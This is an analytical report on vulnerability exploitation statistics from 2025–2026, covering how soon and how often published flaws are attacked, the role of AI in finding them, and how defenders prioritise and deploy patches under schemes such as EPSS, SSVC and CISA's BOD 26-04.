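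This calculation doesn't cover the longer fall since 2023, which has other causes, including the thousands of Linux bug fixes that began receiving CVE numbers in 2024. It also doesn't prove that exploitation will catch up. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days reached only 32 a month, well short of 41, and the total came close to 86 only because attacks in the following months increased. Garrity is right that it is too early to tell.

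### How soon the attacks begin

VulnCheck reports that the median time from publication to the first evidence of attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Comparing a full year with a half-year doesn't distort a median much. The surge in publications distorts it more, because it fills the list with recently published flaws. In the example above, the median would have fallen below 80 days even though attackers behaved exactly as before.

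Garrity also reports that about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were known to be exploited within 31 days, similar to 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The earlier figures must be for half-years, because VulnCheck's counts for all of 2025 include 336 flaws with evidence of exploitation that early. If 194 covers the first half of 2025, about 142 remain for the second. Early exploitation in the first half of 2026 would then be about the same as a year earlier but at least a third higher than in the previous six months.

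The share of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. In the monthly figures, the number exploited by that day fell by 9%, while the number with first evidence of exploitation in the next 31 days rose by 88%, about twice as fast as the number of published flaws. An increase that large is very unlikely to be chance. It could have occurred because attackers were using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits, or because researchers were putting decoys online sooner after each disclosure, as VulnCheck did with OpenEMR.

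Rosendahl's figures for CISA's list show a small rise that seems to contradict the fall but may well disappear. Of the 2026 flaws on the list, 29% had joined it on the day they were published, two percentage points more than for 2025. The 2026 figure covers nine months, and many flaws from those months will join the list later, which will lower the percentage.

Rapid7 reports much shorter times than VulnCheck's 80 days. It counted 43 flaws of high or critical severity that were newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026, on average three days after disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For 2025, Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) gives a median of five days from a serious flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list, down from 8.5 in 2024.

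Mandiant's figure for the average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest value as minus seven days, meaning that, on average, attacks began before the patch or the announcement.

| Publisher | Result | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|
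| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days | All newly exploited flaws, however old |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Median of 5 days | Newly disclosed serious flaws that reached CISA's list |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Average of 3 days | Newly exploited serious flaws |
| Mandiant, latest report | Mean of −7 days | Exploited flaws, including zero-days |

The last column explains much of the difference. A study limited to flaws disclosed in the past year can't include a delay of three years. Rapid7's three-day average also allows for very few long delays, because 29% of the exploitation it tracked began more than a week after disclosure. A few flaws first exploited years after disclosure, like those on VulnCheck's list, would have raised the average to hundreds of days, so Rapid7 must have left them out, unless its "average" is really a median.

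Mandiant's mean can be negative even if most flaws are exploited after the patch. For example, if spies used one zero-day for 55 days before its patch came out, and criminals attacked four other flaws five days after theirs, the mean for the five would be minus seven days. A few long-hidden zero-days can shift the mean a great deal, and cheap labour may have little to do with them. An organisation can't safely rely on any one of these figures to estimate how long it has to install a typical patch.

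### Google's larger increase

According to Greig, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 67%, far more than VulnCheck's 12%. The monthly average for disclosures rose even faster, by about 89%. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

So Google's exploitation rate fell too, from about 0.26% to 0.23%. The fall is small enough that late discovery of exploitation could explain all of it. A flaw disclosed in January 2025 had almost twelve months to enter that year's count, while no flaw in the 2026 count had more than eight months.

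Almost all of the increase in Google's figures comes from flaws it rates as high-risk. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, told Greig that these flaws have a notable, direct effect on the victim and that attackers can usually exploit them reliably and on a wide scale. An attacker who wants many victims would choose such flaws. Google counted 28 exploited high-risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, four times as many per month. If the totals of 127 and 141 include these, attackers exploited the remaining flaws at the same rate in both years, 8.25 a month. The high-risk figures would be less striking if Google's analysts sometimes raised a flaw's rating after learning of attacks on it.

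Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days, and their numbers narrowly support this. Attackers exploited about seven more flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025, while zero-days rose from about eight a month to 11. If the overall count includes all the zero-days, they account for three of the extra seven flaws and n-days for the other four. But n-days started from a much lower level and at least doubled. The jump VulnCheck found in exploitation within the first 31 days after publication fits this growth in n-days well.

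Differences in what Google and VulnCheck count may explain much of the gap between their totals. Google's pace works out at about 106 exploited flaws in six months, compared with VulnCheck's 495. Google's rule would exclude every flaw published before 2026, leaving VulnCheck with between 191 and 347. A third of VulnCheck's flaws are in content management systems, and two companies that protect WordPress sites, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report 90 of the 495. If Google sees few attacks on small websites, and the same third applies to the recent flaws, removing those flaws would leave between 127 and 231. Google may also require stronger evidence of exploitation.

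| Source | Periods compared | Exploited flaws | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | +10% | +45% |
| Google | Monthly average, January to August 2026 with 2025 | +67% | About +89% |
| Rosendahl, from CISA's list | First nine months of 2026 with a year earlier | +37% | +105% |
| Rapid7, serious flaws only | Second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier | Roughly steady | +100% |

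In every row, publications grew faster than exploitation, but the sources disagree about how much exploitation grew. Rapid7 recorded 146 exploited serious flaws in 2025, or about 37 a quarter, then 40 and 43 in the second and third quarters of 2026, so a fourfold rise in serious cases seems unlikely to be a general trend. However, Rapid7 and Google rate severity differently, so they may be counting different flaws.

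By Rapid7's count, the share of serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from under 0.1% in 2022 to 0.8% in 2025, while VulnCheck's ratio mostly fell. Better detection probably explains much of that rise. Rapid7 found only seven exploited flaws in 2022, and the 71 it found in 2024 are fewer than the 78 zero-days that Google now counts for that year. In the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7's rate fell to about 0.5%.

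The supply of public exploit code has also grown. Mitchell (2026), in *Rapid7 says exploits are emerging faster than patches*, reports that it rose 76% year on year in the second quarter, while Rapid7's count of newly exploited flaws hardly changed. If only a shortage of exploits had been holding attackers back, both should have risen. But a lot of the new material is worthless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known flaws. The researchers most often reject an entry because it contains no exploit code.

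### Flaws that AI found

AI is part of the reason P has grown so fast, and Garrity checked whether attackers are more likely to exploit the flaws it helps find. He combined two lists of flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, 1,061 in total, and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8% to 2.2%). Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit these flaws than others, because the rate is close to the overall 1.4%.

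The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of flaws that attackers have exploited so far, while the 1.4% includes old flaws in E but not in P. A fairer comparison for the 1.3% is the share of flaws published in the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited by the end of June, which is between 0.5% and 1% according to VulnCheck's age counts. Attackers may be somewhat more likely to exploit AI-found flaws, but the interval is too wide to be sure. Some of the 1,061 may also have been public for longer than six months.

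Google's study gives a reason to expect a difference. According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low-risk, compared with 69% of the rest. Its researchers attribute this largely to people pointing their agents at sensitive software. But Google rated only 3% of each group above medium risk, so AI found proportionally fewer low-risk flaws but no greater share of the high-risk ones that attackers increasingly use.

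The data from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to look for flaws, are too limited to show how often the flaws it finds are exploited. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. He regards this as a sign of hype. But most of the findings had no CVE number under which anyone could have recorded an attack, so we can infer little from that one case about the other 22,893.

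These figures cover only flaws that defenders found with AI and then disclosed. A flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret enters the statistics later as an ordinary zero-day, if anyone notices it. Garrity's comparison is therefore useful for judging whether AI-assisted disclosure helps attackers, but it can't show how many attackers use AI themselves.

Rapid7 tried to measure that more directly and found that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and objectives. Pogorelec quotes Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, who says the boom in AI discovery is real but that people confuse it with actual exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". The 8% probably underestimates AI use, because investigators rarely learn how an attacker wrote an exploit. It also counts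 reports rather than victims, and one report can cover a single break-in or a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

### How break-ins begin

Breach investigators start with the victims and trace how the attacker got in. Verizon, an American telephone company, publishes the best-known annual study of this kind. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, making this a more common way in than stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in 19 years. The share was 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

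Other investigators get different shares for 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives 32%, with exploits first on its list for the sixth year in a row. Rapid7 gives 24.6%, well behind accounts without multi-factor authentication at 43.9%. IBM's figure is 40%, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Each company sees its own customers' cases, and Mandiant bases its share only on those where it could identify the way in.

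In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with an exploit rose from 20% to 31% while the exploitation rate was falling, but this doesn't prove that attackers used flaws to break into more organisations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breaches begin with an exploit. If the other 800 fall to 445 the next year because more companies adopt two-factor authentication, the same 200 become 31% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share for stolen credentials fell, so a drop in those breaches may explain some of the rise.

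These studies also end too early to test the effect of the latest AI agents. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents Verizon studied run from November 2024 to October 2025, and Verizon says that its data predate the newest models. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the increase. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The 2027 editions should be much more informative.

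### More victims at a lower rate

The share of published flaws that are exploited can fall while attackers do more damage, because it doesn't measure the number of victims and because its denominator grows whenever researchers find more flaws.

Based on VulnCheck's growth figures, attackers began exploiting about 450 flaws in the second half of 2025, when about 24,400 were published, and 495 in the next half-year, when about 35,400 were published. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to published flaws fell by about a quarter. If the average exploited flaw had 100 victims in the first period and 150 in the second (both numbers are invented), the number of victims would still have risen by 65%, from 45,000 to about 74,000.

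A flaw also adds only one to E, however many attackers use it. In Mandiant's investigations, one of the flaws that intruders used most in 2025 was in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. Google's researchers think at least four groups used it before the patch came out in April, and they tracked six more that used it afterwards.

P can grow without making anyone less safe. If an AI agent finds 10,000 minor flaws that no attacker wants, the exploitation rate falls even though every organisation faces the same attacks as before. P can also leave out flaws. Markovic reports that, according to Google, cloud companies often fix flaws that AI finds in their own services without requesting CVE numbers.

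Counts of ransomware victims come closer to measuring harm. Rapid7 counted 8,835 victims posted on extortion groups' websites in 2025, up from 6,034 in 2024, and the number of active groups rose from 102 to 140. The posts aren't broken down by flaw, and many of the break-ins began with stolen passwords. The posts also mostly leave out victims who paid quickly, because groups threaten to name victims to make them pay. The counts confirm that harm can grow while the exploitation rate falls, but they don't show how much of the growth came from software flaws.

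### Predictions and the numbers that would test them

The economic models differ on what happens when attacker labour becomes cheap, and the exploitation rate tests few of their predictions. The table lists each prediction with the measure that would test it.

| Prediction | Measure that would test it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use more flaws, because exploits cost less (Allodi and colleagues) | Newly exploited flaws, with the same detection each year | Between roughly steady and +67%, with changing detection |
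| They start using new flaws sooner (Allodi and colleagues) | Time to first attack, for flaws observed equally long | First attacks 1 to 31 days after publication up 88% at VulnCheck |
| They still need only one exploit per software version (Allodi and colleagues) | Exploited flaws per version | No regular figures |
| They move into rarely used software (Carlini and colleagues) | Number of users of newly exploited products | No regular figures |
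| They attack more victims, including poorer ones (Herley's density test) | Victims per flaw, with their size and losses | Single campaigns only |
| They go after every weak target | Share of flaws exploited, after equal time | Falling or flat so far |

The boldest prediction, that attackers will go after every flaw, fits the data worst. If it were true, the 45% rise in published flaws should have brought at least a similar rise in those attacked within 31 days, but VulnCheck's monthly figures show a rise of 14%. Late discovery of attacks affects this comparison less than the others because the window is 31 days in both years, although some evidence of early attacks surfaces only months afterwards. Attackers may still get to the rest later, but by autumn 2026 most newly published flaws had no known attacks.

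The prediction of earlier exploits has the most support, with the qualification about decoys. But before AI agents existed, delays in the Russian exploit market were already shrinking by about 30% a year, so only a clear break from that trend would suggest an effect of AI. Such a break would be hard to identify because Mandiant's series mixes zero-days with other flaws, and VulnCheck's median moves when publications surge.

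Murphy and Stone's prediction about organisations that are slow to patch is harder to test. It implies that attackers will get more out of old flaws. VulnCheck's count of flaws first attacked more than a year after publication fell slightly, but it leaves out old flaws that were already on the list. If somebody has already used a flaw from 2021, another attacker who scans for it and breaks into a thousand neglected servers doesn't change the count.

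The predictions about victims matter most for small organisations, but there is almost no data to test them. An insurer or a police force might know how many clients or complainants lost money through a particular flaw, but none of the publishers above gives such a figure. They also don't regularly report how many users each newly exploited product has. VulnCheck searches the internet for machines that are still vulnerable to exploited flaws, so it could probably produce rough estimates of these user numbers.

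Some attacks also can't appear in any count of CVEs. Flaws in a website that a company built for itself don't get CVE numbers, because no other customer needs to know about them. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, and lists break-ins through SQL injection, a common flaw in such websites, separately. Agents that look for a new weakness at each target, as Mako did on its practice websites, would mostly find flaws of this kind. Even if attackers used such agents widely, the exploitation rate would stay the same.

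Decoys could provide some of the missing data. A company could keep the same few hundred decoys online for years, some running popular software and others running obscure or custom-built programs, and publish how many separate attackers tried each one and how many got in. An increase in successful attacks on the obscure programs would be good evidence that attackers were moving beyond popular software, and better detection couldn't explain it.

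## How defenders decide what to fix first

Administrators can't wait for better statistics before they choose which patches to install. They can't fix every vulnerability in time, so they have to decide which to fix first, a process security teams call triage.

Most organisations are slow to fix even the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the main figures from Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 these organisations fully fixed 26% of their listed flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

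Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 come to about four, which suggests that organisations fixed as many flaws as before and fell behind because they had more of them. The comparison is rough because it mixes an overall share with a median. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the latest AI agents are probably not the cause.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after the flaw joined CISA's list, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi's median repair time is nine days, but this probably measures repairs on single machines, while Verizon's 43 days is the time an organisation takes to patch every affected machine.

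Verizon's researchers suggest that there may be a "speed of light" for repairs, a limit on how fast they can go when people have to approve each change. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can exceed this limit, but his company sells automation and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His own figures don't fit a fixed limit well. In the first year of his four-year series, 45% of instances were still open after four weeks, so organisations had become much faster by 2024. The number of instances also grew almost eightfold over the series, which may be enough to explain why organisations then slowed down again.

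### Scores, lists and decision trees

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the score reflects how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs and how much damage would follow. Defenders who sort flaws by severity alone act almost as if attackers' work cost nothing, since the score doesn't measure whether an exploit would repay its cost.

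CVSS isn't based on past attacks, so it doesn't get worse when attackers change their habits. But it rules out too few flaws. An organisation that fixes everything rated 7.0 or higher has to fix more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. SANS Internet Storm Center argues that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. That is good advice today, but obscurity protects a program less as exploits take less labour to develop.

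Lists of exploited flaws are based on the assumption that exploits are expensive enough for attackers to keep reusing them. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive, created the agency's list and required federal agencies to fix the flaws on it. An entry remains good evidence that a flaw has been exploited, but absence from the list is much weaker evidence that a flaw is safe.

On 26 August 2026, CISA added a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Citrix had patched the flaw on 30 June, so a customer who waited for the listing would have left it open for eight weeks. Two other flaws added that day were 11 years old, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. If attackers start writing new exploits more often, more victims will be attacked through flaws that aren't on any list yet.

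The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It also gives each flaw a percentile, so a flaw at the 95th percentile is rated more likely to be exploited than 95% of the others (GitHub, 2024).

Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which builds the model and sells support for it, tested how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking would score 1.0 and random guessing about 0.025. Version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data.

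Those scores may be a poor guide to how well EPSS predicts the first attacks on a flaw. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month. VulnCheck found only about 74 newly exploited flaws a month in 2025, well under 1% of that number. The two sources count differently, but EPSS evidently deals mostly with attacks already under way, and a model can predict those well by assuming they will continue. Its overall score could stay high even if it failed to predict which few dozen flaws attackers were about to use for the first time.

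EPSS is trained on attacks made at past labour costs. If those costs collapse, its predictions will be wrong until enough new attacks appear in its data, which will be too late for the first victims. The model also uses published exploit code as a signal, but an attacker who gets a private exploit from an agent has no need to publish it. Tools that rely on the official CVE catalogue also can't rank a flaw that has no record there. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were in public use but missing from the catalogue.

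Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, a short series of questions whose answers lead to an action. Its concept of a flaw's "utility" is close to Herley's density test. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines utility as what an attacker might gain from the flaw relative to the effort. Utility depends on whether the attacker can automate the attack and on how much each victim's system offers.

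To count as automatable, a flaw must let attackers reliably automate finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and making it work. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* gives several reasons why an analyst might answer no:

- nobody can search for the vulnerable component over the network;
- preparing the attack takes "human direction for each target";
- common security settings block the delivery;
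- protections that are on by default make the exploit unreliable.

AI agents undermine the second reason because they can supply the direction themselves. They can also retry an unreliable exploit, but cheap labour does little to get an attack through a blocked connection.

A change in attackers' habits affects SSVC less than EPSS, because only some of SSVC's questions are about past attacks. SSVC depends more on analysts keeping their answers current. CERT/CC tells analysts to consider what is plausible at the time, so one who answered "no" in 2023 when asked whether an attack could be automated may have been right. If agents have since made the attack automatable, that answer is now wrong, but there may not have been an attack yet to alert anyone.

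### Three days to patch

In June 2026 CISA made automation one of four criteria that determine how quickly US agencies have to fix a flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. It doesn't apply to national security systems, to certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, or to private companies. The criteria are:

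- whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, meaning that outsiders can reach it over a network such as the internet;
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities;
- whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it;
- whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control.

The table shows the resulting deadlines from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Agencies must meet them from 7 December 2026.

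| System and flaw | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not listed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exposed, not listed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, listed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Exposed, listed | 14 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days | 3 days and investigation |

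"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, and "investigation" means checking whether an attacker has already got in.

An automatable flaw has a shorter deadline in six of the eight possible cases. The directive's general reason is that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attacks. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said at a briefing reported by Cybersecurity Dive that defenders couldn't take weeks to patch systems that attackers could have "autonomously exploited en masse".

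CISA now requires an exposed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control to be fixed within three days, even if nobody has ever attacked it. Its 2021 directive set deadlines only for flaws listed as exploited.

The directive also lets agencies postpone many fixes. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports CISA's initial analysis of one large agency, where only 1% of instances fell into the three-day category and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But a fix can wait for an upgrade only if attackers can't automate the exploit. If AI agents could automate every attack, no fix could wait that long, and that 60% would be due within 60 days. CISA may then have to ask how much an attack costs per target instead of whether it can be automated.

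CISA says it publishes automation and impact ratings for every CVE. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity found ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs, which would leave agencies to assess the rest themselves. His company, VulnCheck, sells ratings that fill the gap.

Agencies may not be able to meet the deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive points out that many have small security teams and incomplete records of their own equipment. Software makers sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch, and an agency might then have to disconnect the system and work without it. Butera said he was confident that agencies could meet the deadlines. CISA will review them once a year with the aim of shortening them.

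### Fourteen flaws in a thousand

A good ranking helps defenders fix more of the flaws that attackers will exploit, but it can still miss some. As a hypothetical example, suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws and can fix 100 of them in time, and attackers will exploit 14. If the organisation chooses at random, it will fix an average of 1.4 of those 14. With a score that puts half of the exploited flaws in its top 100, it will fix seven and miss seven.

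| Situation | Flaws that attackers will exploit | Fixed in time, random choice | Fixed in time, using the score | Missed, using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 1.4 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploitation doubles in the same pattern | 28 | 2.8 | 14 | 14 |
| Exploitation doubles, and the extra 14 are all outside the top hundred | 28 | 2.8 | 7 | 21 |

In the last row, attackers exploit more of the flaws scored as unlikely targets, such as those in rarely used software. The organisation does the same work but misses three times as many exploited flaws. It might not notice that the score has become less useful, because the top hundred still contains seven exploited flaws.

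Even then, ranking flaws by score works better than choosing at random. Attackers exploit 7% of the flaws in the top hundred and 2.3% of the others, so a flaw in the top hundred is three times as likely to be exploited as one outside it, down from nine times at the start. The organisation should keep using the ranking, but it can no longer assume that low-ranked flaws are safe to leave. To get back to missing only seven exploited flaws, it would have to fix about 600 more, chosen at random from the other 900.

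Administrators fix flaws by installing updates, and one update can fix hundreds of them, although the example treats each flaw as a separate job. Choosing between flaws that the same update fixes is pointless. Triage matters most for organisations that run many different products, each with its own updates.

### Attacked flaws or exposed systems

Security specialists disagree about how much to rely on evidence of attacks. Cisco Talos argues that teams that prioritise purely by CVSS spend their limited time on hypothetical dangers, and that they should concentrate on flaws that attackers already use or probably soon will. Few vulnerabilities are exploited, which supports this view.

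Others would quickly fix every flaw on exposed systems. FOSSA, which sells tools for managing open-source software, calls threat intelligence a lagging indicator and says any organisation might be the first victim. It would use evidence of attacks to bring some repairs forward, but never to cancel the rest. Abbasi finds that the organisations with the best repair records don't wait for CISA to list a flaw. Still, in 2025 organisations fixed only 12.1% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%, although the number they fixed early rose by 30%.

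Much of this disagreement is really about the cost of a repair. Defenders can use a test like the one for attackers:

fix a flaw if p × L > k

where p is the chance that leaving it open leads to a break-in, L is the resulting loss and k is the cost of the repair, including any disruption it causes.

In the triage example, suppose one in ten of the exploited flaws would lead to a break-in at this organisation, each break-in would cost $100,000, and each repair costs $200. Leaving a top-hundred flaw open then costs $700 on average, well above the price of the repair. Leaving any other flaw open costs an average of $78 at the starting rate of exploitation, $156 if exploitation doubles in the same pattern, and $233 if the extra exploitation all falls outside the top hundred. Fixing only the top hundred is therefore the better policy in the first two cases, but in the third every flaw is worth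 fixing. If repairs cost $50 each, fixing everything would be worthwhile in all three cases.

A system that strangers can reach is also much more likely to be broken into. The cheaper exploits are, the stronger the case seems for fixing everything quickly on these exposed systems, because evidence of attacks may come too late to help. Waiting for such evidence is more reasonable for internal systems, where an attacker first needs another way in. CISA's table roughly follows this logic.

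### When the patch causes the outage

A patch can also stop a system from working. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a run of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. According to the report, organisations are racing to patch the flaws that AI tools uncover, which can cause new glitches. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

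Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) go further and consider emergency patching a major cause of some outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The connection is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on expert opinion. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade, which may not have been a security patch.

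The $200 repair cost in the example could be $60 for staff time plus $140 for the risk of disruption, if one patch in 500 causes a $70,000 outage. If skipping the usual tests doubles that risk, the repair costs $340. Rushing is still worthwhile for a flaw in the top hundred, which costs $700 to leave open, but not for any of the others, even in the worst case. An organisation that rushes every patch may therefore lose more to outages than it saves by preventing break-ins.

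Installing a patch on a few machines first is a reasonable compromise, because it reveals many problems with only a short delay. A hurried patch may also fail to fix the flaw completely, as PaperCut's first two patches did.

### Reports arrive faster than repairs

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* places the shortage further upstream, among software maintainers. It divides the cost of dealing with a flaw into generating a report, checking it, showing what damage the flaw could do, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing the fix. AI has made generating reports very cheap. If the later steps still need a maintainer's attention, more reports will lengthen the queue.

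In the paper's best example, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser's code and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, or about one in five. By the paper's estimate, checking each report takes between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Including the rejected reports, checking therefore costs between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, which could easily be more than the cost of running the model.

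Mozilla was able to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, using systems it had built to remove duplicate reports, test patches and prepare releases. Volunteers who maintain a small project in their evenings have no such systems. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of some schemes for reporting flaws to backlogs of reports, including one run by the developers of cURL, a tool for transferring data.

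The paper proposes that companies that depend on open-source software pay for more of the work. A company that finds a flaw would check it and send the maintainers a tested patch with the report. The paper proposes measuring these efforts by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, because a large number of unchecked reports could identify many flaws and still leave users less safe.

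Murphy and Stone argue that for customers of large software makers, the problem is more often installing patches that already exist. AI may help maintainers write fixes faster, but customers would then have more fixes to install.

### Protection that needs no forecast

Some measures work even if nobody can predict which flaw attackers will use next. The simplest is to take systems off the public internet. In the worst case of the triage example, the organisation misses 21 exploited flaws. If those flaws are spread evenly across its systems and it disconnects half of them from the public internet, attackers can reach only about ten of the flaws directly.

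Reducing exposure also gives agencies more time under CISA's directive. They must fix an unlisted, automatable flaw that gives total control within three days on an exposed system, but within 60 days on any other. Inside Privacy notes that deadlines change when the facts do. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, agencies have only three days even on a system that isn't exposed, where an intruder who got in some other way could still use it.

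Automatic updates make patching cheaper, so fewer flaws have to wait. In the example, they would remove the $60 of staff time but not the $140 expected cost of disruption. The software's maker can reduce that cost by sending each update to a small share of customers first and stopping if something breaks. If this cut the chance of an outage from one in 500 to one in 5,000, the total cost would fall to $14 per flaw, and every flaw in the example would be worth fixing. The organisation would also no longer be limited to 100 repairs.

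Segmentation divides a network into parts, so that someone who breaks into one can't easily reach the others. It reduces the loss from a break-in but doesn't prevent the first one. If the average loss fell from $100,000 to $20,000, the worst-case expected cost of leaving a low-ranked flaw open would fall from $233 to $47. Segmentation also gives the attacker more work, though an agent can do some of it cheaply.

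Filters block suspicious traffic before it reaches the vulnerable program, as Cloudflare's did in one of the PaperCut attacks. A filter that recognises only one known exploit protects less than it used to, since it works best when attackers have only one exploit per software version. Restricting access to known users or networks is more reliable because it keeps most attackers out, whichever exploit they have.

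All of these measures have drawbacks. Staff may need to reach a disconnected system from home, and a strict filter can lock out customers. Some equipment can't update itself, and dividing up an old network can take months. The measures are most useful where a predicted ranking is least reliable, such as on exposed systems that run software with few users.

### What small organisations can do

A village library can't run a decision tree for every flaw on every machine, and may not even know which plugins its website uses. The most realistic approach is to have less to maintain, by deleting unused plugins and accounts and moving email, files and the website to services whose providers install the patches. Murphy and Stone note that cloud services get patched faster than software that customers run themselves, because the provider doesn't have to wait for customers to install the patch.

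For whatever remains, the library can turn on automatic updates and make sure print servers and administration pages can't be reached from the internet. Strong passwords with two-factor authentication would have kept the FortiGate attacker of early 2026 out of many networks. Backups that an intruder can't delete limit the damage when one gets in. None of this requires following CISA's list, and someone without security training can do most of it in a few days.

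Murphy and Stone recommend keeping a complete list of equipment and software, and putting one person in charge with the authority to act. They recommend that larger organisations also measure how long patches take to reach every machine. They also advise customers to check a supplier's security record before signing a contract, including its past breaches and how often it releases patches, because customers have much less influence afterwards.

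Customers can't install a patch that their supplier hasn't delivered. Heartbleed, a serious flaw found in 2014, was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many other products contain. The fix was simple, but owners of affected firewalls and industrial controllers had to wait for each manufacturer to add it to the product and test it. That took weeks, and products whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got the fix.

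Suppliers therefore have to do much of what small customers can't. They should turn on automatic updates by default, release them in stages, and keep administration pages off the internet unless a customer chooses otherwise. They should say in advance how long they will keep fixing each product. Website hosts can update plugins for all their customers and filter attacks on plugins whose developers have disappeared.

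Some rules already push suppliers in this direction. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to follow rules matching CISA's directive by 7 December 2026. Private customers that share a platform with a federal agency may also benefit. Murphy and Stone would go further and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. They also propose that governments subsidise security audits for small organisations, because a lawsuit is a poor way to get a struggling clinic to hire a security expert.

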